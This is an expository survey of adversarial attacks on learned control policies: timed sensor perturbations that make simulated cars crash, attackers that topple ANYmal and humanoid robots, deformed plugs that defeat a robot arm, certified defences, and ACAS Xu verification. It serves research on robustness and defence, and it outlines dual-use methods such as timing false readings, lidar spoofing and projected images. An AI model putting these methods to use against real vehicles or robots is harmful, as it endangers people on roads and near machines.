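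It is much less clear that the new policy is safer. On nuPlan, the two policies collided at nearly the same rate, in 9.53 and 9.61 per cent of runs. On the Waymo scenes, the new policy collided more often, in 2.25 per cent of runs compared with 1.92. The nuPlan figures also conflict with the paper's definition of its score, the share of runs in which the car reaches its goal without a collision. If 9.53 per cent of runs include a collision, that share cannot exceed 90.47 per cent. The score and the collision rate may count different things, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

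The nuPlan test also used replayed traffic, which follows its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. Some of the collisions may therefore involve a recorded car driving into an ego vehicle that stopped where the human driver had not. Replayed cars also do not look for weaknesses in the ego vehicle's driving. The researchers could have tested the normal driver among the probing cars they had already trained, but they report no such comparison.

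Uncertainty is a reasonable guide to where a policy will fail. When Marvi and colleagues sorted drivers by uncertainty, the most uncertain tenth failed in 14.96 per cent of runs and the least uncertain tenth in 1.01 per cent. But a policy can also make mistakes confidently. KataGo, for example, usually predicted an almost certain win while the ring attack was defeating it. If a driving policy had a similar weakness, a probing car rewarded for finding uncertainty might never find it.

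### Unfamiliar traffic and traffic trained to win

The benchmarks in these studies measure how a driver copes with traffic it has not trained with. An attack measures how it copes with traffic that has trained against it. Let $V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ now stand for the driver's average score when the surrounding cars follow policy $\pi_\alpha$. With eight fixed kinds of traffic, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_8$, Wei and colleagues report

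$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_k),$$

whereas a test against attackers tries to find

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha \in \mathcal{C}} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of attackers that the test's rules allow. The original driver's average is 58.5. It scored 49.0 against the Intelligent Driver Model, so its minimum is at most 49.0 if $\mathcal{C}$ includes such ordinary cars. The minimum could be far lower, because nobody chose or trained any of the eight kinds of traffic to make this driver fail. Adding a ninth or tenth kind would make the average more informative, but we would still know little about the minimum.

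Wei, Marvi, Sisask and their colleagues do not report a test in which attackers train against the frozen driver. In the GIGAFLOW results above, the driver also faced only copies of itself or traffic that had not trained against it. Wei and colleagues cite two methods from 2026, ADV-0 and AWM, that improve a planner by training it among cars that learn to expose its failures. These methods produce the kind of attackers such a test needs, but researchers would still have to train new ones against a large self-play driver after its own training had ended.

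Such a test looks practical to run. The attackers in the humanoid games needed less than 3 per cent of their victims' training, and the original ring attacker in Go needed up to 14 per cent. For a driver trained for 100 billion steps, the same shares would be 3 to 14 billion steps. Marvi and colleagues' system ran about 46,000 steps per second on a single modest graphics processor, and at that speed the attack would take between 18 hours and three and a half days. This estimate is rough, since a larger victim network would run more slowly and the attack might need more training. Defining $\mathcal{C}$ would probably take more work than the training. Its rules must keep the attackers from learning to ram the car without excluding things that a hostile driver could do on a real road.

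## Driving policies attacked through their sensor readings

A test that alters a policy's sensor readings needs a limit on how far each reading can differ from its true value. It doesn't need a rule against other vehicles ramming the car, because the surrounding traffic behaves normally.

At step $t$ the true state is $s_t$, but the policy receives $s_t + \delta_t$. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes at that step and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the changes that achieve

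$$\max_{\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big], \quad a_t = \pi_\nu(s_t + \delta_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t), \quad |\delta_{t,i}| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over the individual readings. The next state depends on the true state and the action, so a false reading does harm only through the action it provokes. Because the sum covers the whole drive, the attacker can use one change to move the car into a position where a later change causes a crash.

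### Small changes that add up

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that played Atari video games from the screen image. They computed each change from the network's gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

Here $J$ rises as the network's usual action becomes less likely, so the attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises $J$. The network received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each number affects the output with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.001 in the harmful direction then shifts the output by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.002.

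In many of the experiments, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. An attacker without access to the network could train another policy on the same game and use it to compute the changes. These changes did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games.

### Choosing the moment

Most moments in a left turn are poor ones for an attack. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the oncoming lane at 10 metres per second and can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared. It needs

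$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 6.6 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If a false reading makes it speed up 30 metres before the lane, the next true reading still gives it time to brake. The same false reading just before the 6.6-metre mark may leave the car unable to stop, however accurate the later readings are.

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a policy playing the Atari game Pong by altering the image only when the policy's estimate of its future reward was high, which meant it was close to scoring. About 120 changes per game, timed this way, did far more harm than 125 made at every tenth image. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports a timed attack that did as much damage in five Atari games as a constant attack, with a quarter as many changes.

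### Crashes from about three false readings

*Less is More* (2024) applied timed attacks to a simulated left turn across traffic and reports that, in most cases, more than 90 per cent of runs ended in a collision within three attacks. Junchao Fan and Xiaolin Chang, who worked on that paper, then worked with Lei on a way to train such attackers more reliably. Their paper, *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), used the traffic simulator SUMO for two tasks, an unprotected left turn and a merge from a ramp. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. It receives the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, angle, speed and direction of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions.

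A run lasts at most 30 steps, and in the main comparison the attacker may alter the readings in only four of them:

$$\tilde s_t = s_t + x_t \delta_t, \qquad x_t \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_t x_t \leq 4.$$

At each step, the attacker chooses whether to attack and selects a target acceleration for the car. A separate procedure then uses the policy's gradients to alter the sensor readings, by at most 0.05 each, so that the policy's output is as close as possible to that target. The attacker receives a reward only when one of its attacks leads to a crash.

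With four strikes per run, an untrained attacker may go a long time without any reward to learn from. The researchers therefore collected successful attacks by earlier attackers and trained an "expert" network, $\pi_e$, to copy them. While the new attacker learns, it pays a penalty for differing from the expert:

$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_e).$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. The weight $\beta$ shrinks as the attacker's results improve, because the expert is a mediocre attacker. On its own, the expert caused crashes in 51 per cent of left turns and 16 per cent of merges.

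The table shows how often the car crashed. The victims learned to drive with PPO, SAC or TD3, all standard algorithms. The plain attacker trained without an expert, and the next two columns give results for attackers that used an expert in older ways.

| Victim and task | No attack | Plain attacker | Expert in the reward | Expert as a constraint | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 53.5% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
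| PPO, merge | 0% | 82.5% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 82.5% |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| SAC, merge | 1% | 69.8% | 68.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3, merge | 0% | 65.5% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

The new attackers struck about three times per run on average. Their method tied with the plain attacker on one merge and lost to it on another, although Fan and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the others. Its average collision rate was 72.4 per cent, compared with 64.0 for the plain attacker, but most of that gain comes from the TD3 left turn. Without that case, the averages are 70.7 and 69.0 per cent. The plain attacker's results in that case also varied widely between training runs, so the expert may help mainly by preventing occasional failures in training.

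Each of these victim policies trained for only 14,000 steps, or roughly 500 full-length runs, while each attacker trained for 512,000. The humanoid victims, by contrast, had trained far longer than their attackers. A driving policy trained for billions of steps might be much harder to fool.

A change of 0.05 may also be larger than it sounds. If the simulator scales distances so that 1 stands for 200 metres, the range within which the policy receives data on other vehicles, the attacker can misplace an oncoming car by 10 metres. A careful human driver given the same false distance might crash too, so it is still hard to decide whether the policy is at fault, even when the other traffic is well behaved.

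### Training drivers against false readings

In adversarial training, the driver learns while an attacker alters its sensor readings. Many earlier versions treated this as a zero-sum game, which can give the attacker the wrong goal. In the SUMO tasks, the driver earns its speed divided by 15 at each step and loses 1 for a crash. At 13 metres per second, it earns 0.87 per step. If it is made to stand still for ten steps, it loses 8.7. If it crashes five steps before the end, it loses 1 plus the 4.3 it would still have earned. A zero-sum attacker would therefore prefer delaying the driver to causing a crash.

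Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead reward the attacker only for crashes, which makes the game general-sum: one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In their method, IGCARL, the attacker may alter every step and learns to plan several changes in sequence. The driver has to satisfy two constraints as it learns. With true readings, its actions must carry little risk of a crash, according to the attacker's own estimate of its future reward. With false readings, its action must stay close to the one it would have taken otherwise:

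$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi_\nu(s) - \pi_\nu(s + \delta)\big)^2\Big] \leq 0.01.$$

Training penalises the driver for breaking either constraint and increases the penalty for as long as the driver keeps breaking it.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a method that trains a driving policy against timed attacks that alter its sensor readings in at most five of 30 steps. Because this gives the policy few false readings to learn from, CARRL stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It also requires the policy to act consistently, but only on attacked steps.

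Both teams tested their driving policies on an unprotected left turn. The table shows the share of runs in which the car completed the turn, alongside the best result from any other policy in the same test.

| Largest change per reading | IGCARL | Best other driver | CARRL | Best other driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 99.2% | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 96.3% | 68.0% |
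| 0.05 | 87.2% | 68.2% | 95.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.3% | 38.7% |

Both methods protected the driver against larger changes without reducing its success in ordinary traffic. The 27.9 per cent gain reported in the IGCARL paper is relative and amounts to 19 percentage points. Under the smallest change, three of the other drivers did slightly better than IGCARL's.

IGCARL's driver apparently succeeded more often against changes of up to 0.05 than against changes of up to 0.03. An attacker with the larger limit can still make the smaller changes, so unless the researchers trained a separate driver for each limit, the worst-case success rate at 0.05 is no higher than the 74.5 per cent measured at 0.03. The better result at 0.05 would then mean that the attacker with the larger limit learned a weaker attack.

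The table does not show which defence is better. CARRL's attacker could strike only five times, and the CARRL paper does not compare its method with IGCARL. Both papers tested an older defence, DARRL, which completed 98.5 per cent of unattacked turns in one paper and 81.7 per cent in the other, so differences in training or set-up changed the same method's result by about 17 points.

CARRL's driver also gave up some speed for safety. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 metres per second, compared with 12.97 for the PPO driver. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, it would stop in 7.9 metres rather than 11.1, so some of its resistance to attacks may come from driving slowly. A comparison with an ordinary driver held to the same speed would have helped test this. IGCARL's driver gave up much less, averaging 12.57 metres per second, about 4 per cent below the fastest driver in its test.

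Wei, Fan and colleagues also let the attacker act at every step, and compared CARRL with a version trained against these constant attacks. CARRL had 26.83 per cent fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its runs must have ended with the car neither crashing nor getting across the junction. Waiting in response to false readings makes the car safer, but it could help an attacker who wants to block the junction.

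Neither paper describes training an attacker from scratch against the finished driving policy with its weights frozen. Attackers trained that way beat the repaired versions of the humanoid runner and KataGo.

### What someone outside the car could change

The SUMO attacks require access to the car's computers and a copy of the policy's network. An attacker with that much access could probably falsify the acceleration command without having to fool the policy.

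Some of the Atari attacks need even deeper access. Huang and colleagues note that their changes of 0.001 vanish when the image is stored in the usual format with 256 levels of brightness, because one level is about 0.004. No object in front of an ordinary camera could produce such small changes, so the attacker would have to insert them after the software had converted the image from that format.

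An attacker outside the car can stick a printed patch on a sign, paint the road or project an image onto it. They can also aim a laser at a lidar sensor and send pulses that resemble reflections from an object. All of these alter the raw camera or lidar data, which the car's perception software turns into positions and speeds. The attacker can't set each of those numbers separately, but may be able to make the software report a vehicle that does not exist, a much larger error than 0.05. A projector or laser would also suit a timed attack, because its operator could switch it on just as the car enters the junction, whereas paint and patches affect every passing car whenever it detects them.

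Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but did not test this. Wei, Fan and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Buddareddygari and others designed a fixed visual patch to steer a car towards a chosen state. According to Fan, Wei and colleagues, physical attacks are costly, sensitive to surroundings and other conditions, and often fail to carry over to new situations. The SUMO experiments start with false readings, so they don't test whether anyone at the roadside could produce them.

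Natural sensor errors are rarely the worst possible ones. In IGCARL's tests, random errors of up to 0.05 in total size changed its driving policy's actions only slightly.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain size will succeed. The method adds random noise to the readings many times and averages the network's outputs. An average over many noisy copies of a scene can't change abruptly when the scene shifts a little. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, including one for highway driving. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The policy keeps its choice under any change smaller than

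$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is a step-wise guarantee. CROP can also give a lower bound on the total reward for a run.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the whole run directly, against an attacker who adapts to what has happened so far. Their limit $B$ applies to all changes in the run together, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the attacker may save it for the critical moment. They prove that the worst case is no worse than spending all of $B$ on one reading at the first step. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it therefore succeeds under attack with probability at least

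$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed score was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under an actual attack.

The SUMO attacks are too large for this kind of guarantee to help much. Three strikes that change all 26 readings by 0.05 add up to $B = 0.05\sqrt{78} \approx 0.44$. If a driver completes 99 per cent of its turns with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula guarantees success in only about 2 per cent of runs under attack. Noise of 0.4 would raise the guarantee to 89 per cent if the driver still completed 99 per cent of its turns. But that noise would typically misplace each of the other cars by tens of metres, since 1 stands for 200 metres on the scale used. The certificates also apply to the policy with noise added and depend on sampling, whereas exact verification proves properties of the network itself.

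Both certificates assume that the rules governing how traffic moves stay fixed and that only the readings change, so neither covers another car that behaves strangely. An oncoming driver who feints leaves $\delta_t$ at zero but takes the policy's car into situations that the certified runs never included. A guarantee that the policy will keep its choice can even be unwelcome here. The policy can't tell a small false change in the other car's speed from a small real one, so if it is certified to ignore false changes of that size, it will ignore real ones too.

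## A four-legged robot made to fall by small disturbances

A walking robot has to keep its balance at every step, so an attack can make it fail even on an empty floor, where a car would have nothing to hit. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers to topple the four-legged robot ANYmal by combining false sensor readings, awkward commands and light pushes.

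The ETH Zurich team attacked two walking policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. One was a simple "blind" policy with no information about the terrain. Takahiro Miki and colleagues developed the other, which the winning team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. Shi and colleagues describe this second policy's real-world failures as rare.

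### Keeping the disturbances realistic

Shi and colleagues limited the attacker's disturbances based on experience of running robots in the field, because a push of 10,000 newtons would always knock over a 50-kilogram robot and nobody would learn anything about the policy. The table gives the competition policy's limits, which apply to each axis separately.

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Limit |
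|---|---|---|
| Commands | The walking speed and turning rate that the policy must follow | 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s |
| Orientation | The robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Pushes | Forces on the feet, to imitate stumbles and slips | 15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the limit took at least 0.2 seconds.

The researchers did not alter the joint sensor readings because the errors in them are negligible. The orientation estimate is less reliable, since it depends on noisy inertial sensors and an imperfect model of the robot. Its error reached almost 3 degrees when the researchers compared it with motion-capture recordings on a flat indoor floor. The error tends to be larger on slippery or uneven ground, so the attacker's limit is within the range of errors that occur naturally.

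However, natural errors do not choose their moment. A trotting robot stands on two diagonal feet at a time and tips about the line between them, roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If nothing corrects a small lean $\phi_0$, it grows as

$$\phi(t) = \phi_0 \cosh\big(t\sqrt{g/h}\big),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. For illustration, if $h$ is half a metre and the next pair of feet lands 0.4 seconds later, a lean of 3 degrees grows to about 9. An error that hides the lean for that long does far more harm than one that comes and goes.

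Other work also suggests that timing matters. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack on the readings of simulated four-legged robots concentrated on body orientation and the front legs. Its strength rose and fell periodically, perhaps in step with the gait. A survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), suggests that an attacker could learn the stride pattern from a video feed and time disturbances to match it.

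### The attacker's reward

The attacker is a neural network with weights $\theta$, trained with PPO. At every step it receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs the disturbances. Training looks for the weights that achieve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ equals 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker loses a point at every step until then and scores higher the sooner the robot falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the attacker's total discounted loss is about 40 points if the robot falls after one second and about 87 if it falls after four.

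The term $r_t$ gives the attacker some reward before the robot falls:

$$r_t = c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\Big(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\max,j}} - 1\Big).$$

Here $g_z$ rises as the body tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are its roll and pitch rates, and $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$. The last sum rewards torques above the joints' limits. The attack still worked without the first two terms or without the third, but training took two to three times as long.

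The final term of the objective penalises jerky output. Without it, the attacker switched abruptly between its largest positive and negative disturbances, which toppled the simulated robot but did not resemble real estimation errors. The norm $\|\theta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit in layer $i$. The product of these norms over all layers limits how much a change in the input can change the output. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 2, changing every input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.12. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

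Shi and colleagues also tried a zero-sum version, in which the attacker's reward was the negative of the walking policy's. That attacker never made the robot fall. Like a zero-sum attacker in the driving tasks, it earned more reward by prolonging bad performance than by causing a failure that ended the run.

### Pushes from one side, then the other

The researchers demonstrated their method on the blind policy in simulation, with the robot walking forwards at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. The attacker learned to topple the robot. It could push the body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons sideways, but only towards one side. A push of 100 newtons would accelerate a free 50-kilogram body at 2 metres per second squared.

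Fine-tuning the policy against this attacker made it more robust to those pushes. The researchers then trained a new attacker that could push towards either side. This attacker toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing in the direction unavailable to the first, so the added robustness did not extend even to mirror images of the original pushes. The cycle resembles the one in the humanoid games, except that here the researchers had deliberately limited the first attacker to one side.

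In a similar experiment, they trained a policy with random pushes that came only from roughly ahead or behind. The first attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After they fine-tuned the policy, a second attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the right. Another round of fine-tuning made the robot more resistant to pushes from both sides, but they measured this with constant pushes rather than a third attacker.

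Four standard push tests would not have revealed the weakness. The pushes were constant, changed at random every two seconds, applied at maximum force in a random direction, or limited to 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

The comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because it could change its push at every step. But the researchers also trained another policy with random pushes that changed faster, five times a second, with forces of up to 100 newtons. This policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random pushes, but a learned attacker with the same force limit still toppled it.

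People found the weakness hard to exploit. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled pushes and some of the commands. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker took 1.38 seconds, although it could change its output only five times a second and received no joint readings.

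### The competition policy in simulation and on the real robot

Shi and colleagues first tested the competition policy against an attacker that could change only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not accurately reproduce the pushes on hardware. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the simulated robot fell. The real ANYmal lost its balance in the same way, and the researchers stopped the run just before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

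This agreement is good evidence that the simulator captured a real weakness. It doesn't show that errors of 2 degrees are safe, since an attacker trained with that limit from the start might have found a different sequence that made the robot fall. On the real robot, the attack's errors were also added to the estimator's own error, so the total may have exceeded 3 degrees.

In simulation, the researchers also trained attackers with every combination of the three channels. Commands, orientation errors or pushes alone could not topple the robot within the limits, but any two together could. Testing each disturbance separately would therefore have missed these failures. Real falls seem to have mixed causes too. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of falls in humanoid robots, identifies six causes in hardware experiments and reports that they rarely occur alone. For example, a sensor may drift while something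 pushes the robot, or a foot may slip during a delay in the control signal.

This attack would be hard for an outsider to carry out, because it requires taking over the robot's command link and corrupting its orientation estimate, in time with its movements. The experiment is more useful as a search for the mildest combination of ordinary faults that makes the robot fall.

### How well fine-tuning worked

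To repair the competition policy, the researchers trained an attacker that used all three channels. They then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that it would face the attacker instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because frequent falls can make a policy too cautious.

New attackers could not topple the repaired policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up while its operator added disturbances by hand. The repaired policy did better than the original on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance.

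The repair barely affected the robot's ordinary walking. Across four kinds of terrain, its average error in following commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. By contrast, the repaired humanoid runner and the Go network retrained over nine rounds both lost some of their ordinary skill.

It is encouraging that the new attacks failed, but they came from the same search method, which usually settles on one strategy per run. The attacks also did not alter the policy's 208 terrain-height readings, which Shi and colleagues think are probably vulnerable too. The method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, whose controller plans from equations of motion and has no trained network, so, as with the highway planners, this kind of weakness does not require a learned policy.

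### A humanoid on stairs and an arm with a plug

A two-legged robot has less margin for error. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their attacker alters sensor readings, actions and joint torques. It is penalized a fixed amount for every step at which it intervenes, so it has to find the moments when the robot is easiest to topple. In one simulated run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then intervened a few times as the robot was about to climb stairs, and the robot fell.

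A policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4 per cent of simulated runs with such disturbances, but in none against the learned attacker. After adversarial training, the success rate under attack was 95.7 per cent. That figure may be too high if the attacker was not retrained against the finished policy.

On the real robot, the researchers tested the policies on difficult ground without an attacker, with 20 trials for each terrain.

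| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Learned attacker | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Over all 100 trials, failures fell from 36 to 10. The difference on grass alone is only three trials and could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that training against deliberate attacks in simulation also helps a physical robot handle ordinary hazards.

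A robot arm can fail because of the shape of the object it holds. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for slightly deformed USB plugs that an arm would fail to insert. Their program shifts a few points on the plug's surface, bends the rest smoothly to match, and tests the arm's frozen policy on the new shape in a simulator. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and varies them again.

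The researchers 3D-printed two of the resulting plugs and tried each 40 times on a real arm. The policy inserted the normal plug in 90 per cent of trials and the deformed ones in 22.5 and 55 per cent. In simulation, the success rates had been 96, 25 and 45 per cent. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the policy on each deformed plug raised the real success rates on those plugs to 90 and 82.5 per cent. Each copy had to learn only one new shape, and the researchers did not search for other shapes that would make it fail.

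### Contests against other robots and people

In a physical contest, the opponent takes the place of the artificial disturbance. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced small drones at up to 22 metres per second. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other in simulation, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent. Policies trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but they had adapted to their particular training partners. When each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average.

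The best policy was trained against many different opponents. Four real drones using this policy completed 91 per cent of the race on average, compared with about 90 per cent in simulation. In five real one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the policy finished every time, while he completed 53 per cent of the course on average. But he was usually behind and had little chance to get in the drone's way. He also wanted to win, whereas an attacker might be willing to lose a drone to cause a crash.

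*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained G1 humanoids to box through self-play. A boxer loses when any part of its body except the feet touches the ground, so its opponent gains directly from making it fall. Each policy chooses 32 numbers, which a separate network turns into joint movements learned from recordings of professional boxers. This keeps the robots upright during training, but it also limits the moves their opponents can make. The paper's argument that the policies approach an equilibrium covers only movements that this network can produce. A boxer trained this way has probably never faced an opponent that lies down or grabs its leg. The researchers ran the policies on two real robots but reported win rates only for simulated bouts.

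Table tennis players look for weaknesses in their opponents. Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, uses policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026, it beat seven ranked professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

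These wins show that a learned policy can beat skilled people who are trying to make it fail, at least for a few matches. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) suggests that Ace could eventually beat the top-ranked man, but that leading players' ability to adapt may be an obstacle. A player who could practise against a fixed version of Ace for weeks would be a harder test than one who plays it only once.

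### Where simulation and hardware disagree

An attack found in a simulator may exploit a mistake in the simulator. Contact and friction are hard to model, and a small error in either can grow over a stride, as a small lean does. The ANYmal and USB plug attacks worked on real machines, but these are only a few examples, and one of the two plugs caused fewer failures on the real arm than in simulation. Goel and colleagues warn that such attacks may not transfer to other tasks and objects. The pushes on ANYmal and the altered torques on the G1, however, have not been tested as attacks on hardware.

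Researchers can make a simulated attacker more realistic, and the attack more credible, by giving the attacker less information. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes a learned attacker that jams the signals of a simulated drone. The attacker caused a failure in every run, even when its readings were noisy or left out the drone's speed. Limiting the attacker's information doesn't, however, correct errors in how the drone is simulated.

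The opposite error is harder to notice, because a search in simulation cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. On the real G1, the policy trained with random disturbances often tripped over thin ridges between two kinds of terrain. The ridges barely showed up on the robot's height map, so an attacker that only changed the heights on a simulated map might never have found the problem. In simulation, designers may replace the closed linkages in some two-legged robots' legs with a simpler chain of joints. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) models the linkages and adds adversarial training. Both steps matter, since a policy trained with the linkages but without the adversary succeeded in only 12 per cent of runs when its commands were noisiest.

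A method's assumptions can also exclude some disturbances. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) updates a drone's safety guarantees as it learns how the surrounding disturbances behave. The method requires those disturbances to be well behaved, so it does not directly support cases such as the paper's example of a person abruptly pushing the drone.

One remedy is to start from failures on real machines. *SafeFall* reproduced its six causes of falls in simulation, combining up to three at a time according to how often they had occurred together on hardware. This produced 81,920 simulated runs, which would still not include any cause that never appeared in the hardware experiments.

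The reward, as well as the simulator, can affect how well a policy transfers to a real robot. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares drone policies rewarded for winning races with policies rewarded continuously for progress along the course. Both kinds trained in the same simulator and flew on the same hardware, but the policies trained to win transferred more reliably.

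## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Unlike failed attacks, a proof can show that a policy has no weakness left, at least for a single decision by a small network. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks receive a few numbers about a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and recommend whether to turn and how sharply.

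### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems called ACAS X, whose designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with uncertain observations. They write down the probabilities of each movement and the cost of each outcome, so a computer can work out the best advice in advance by *dynamic programming*. In the simplest version, where the state is fully known, the method computes the value $U$ of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

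$$U(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, U(s')\Big].$$

*Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) explains that reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can write down $P$ and the policy has to be learned from experience.

For ACAS Xu, dynamic programming produced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. These networks were not trained by deep reinforcement learning, although Marzari and colleagues group them with policies that were. Someone verifying an ACAS Xu network can compare a suspicious output with the original table, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no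 such table to check against.

The system has seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five inputs. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can keep its course, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

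Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

### Searching for an unsafe input

Verifying ACAS Xu means checking whether any encounter in an input set $\mathcal{X}$ leads to an output in the unsafe set $\mathcal{Y}$. In one of the standard properties, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying fast towards the aircraft. $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every output that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters but left infinitely many situations between them untested.

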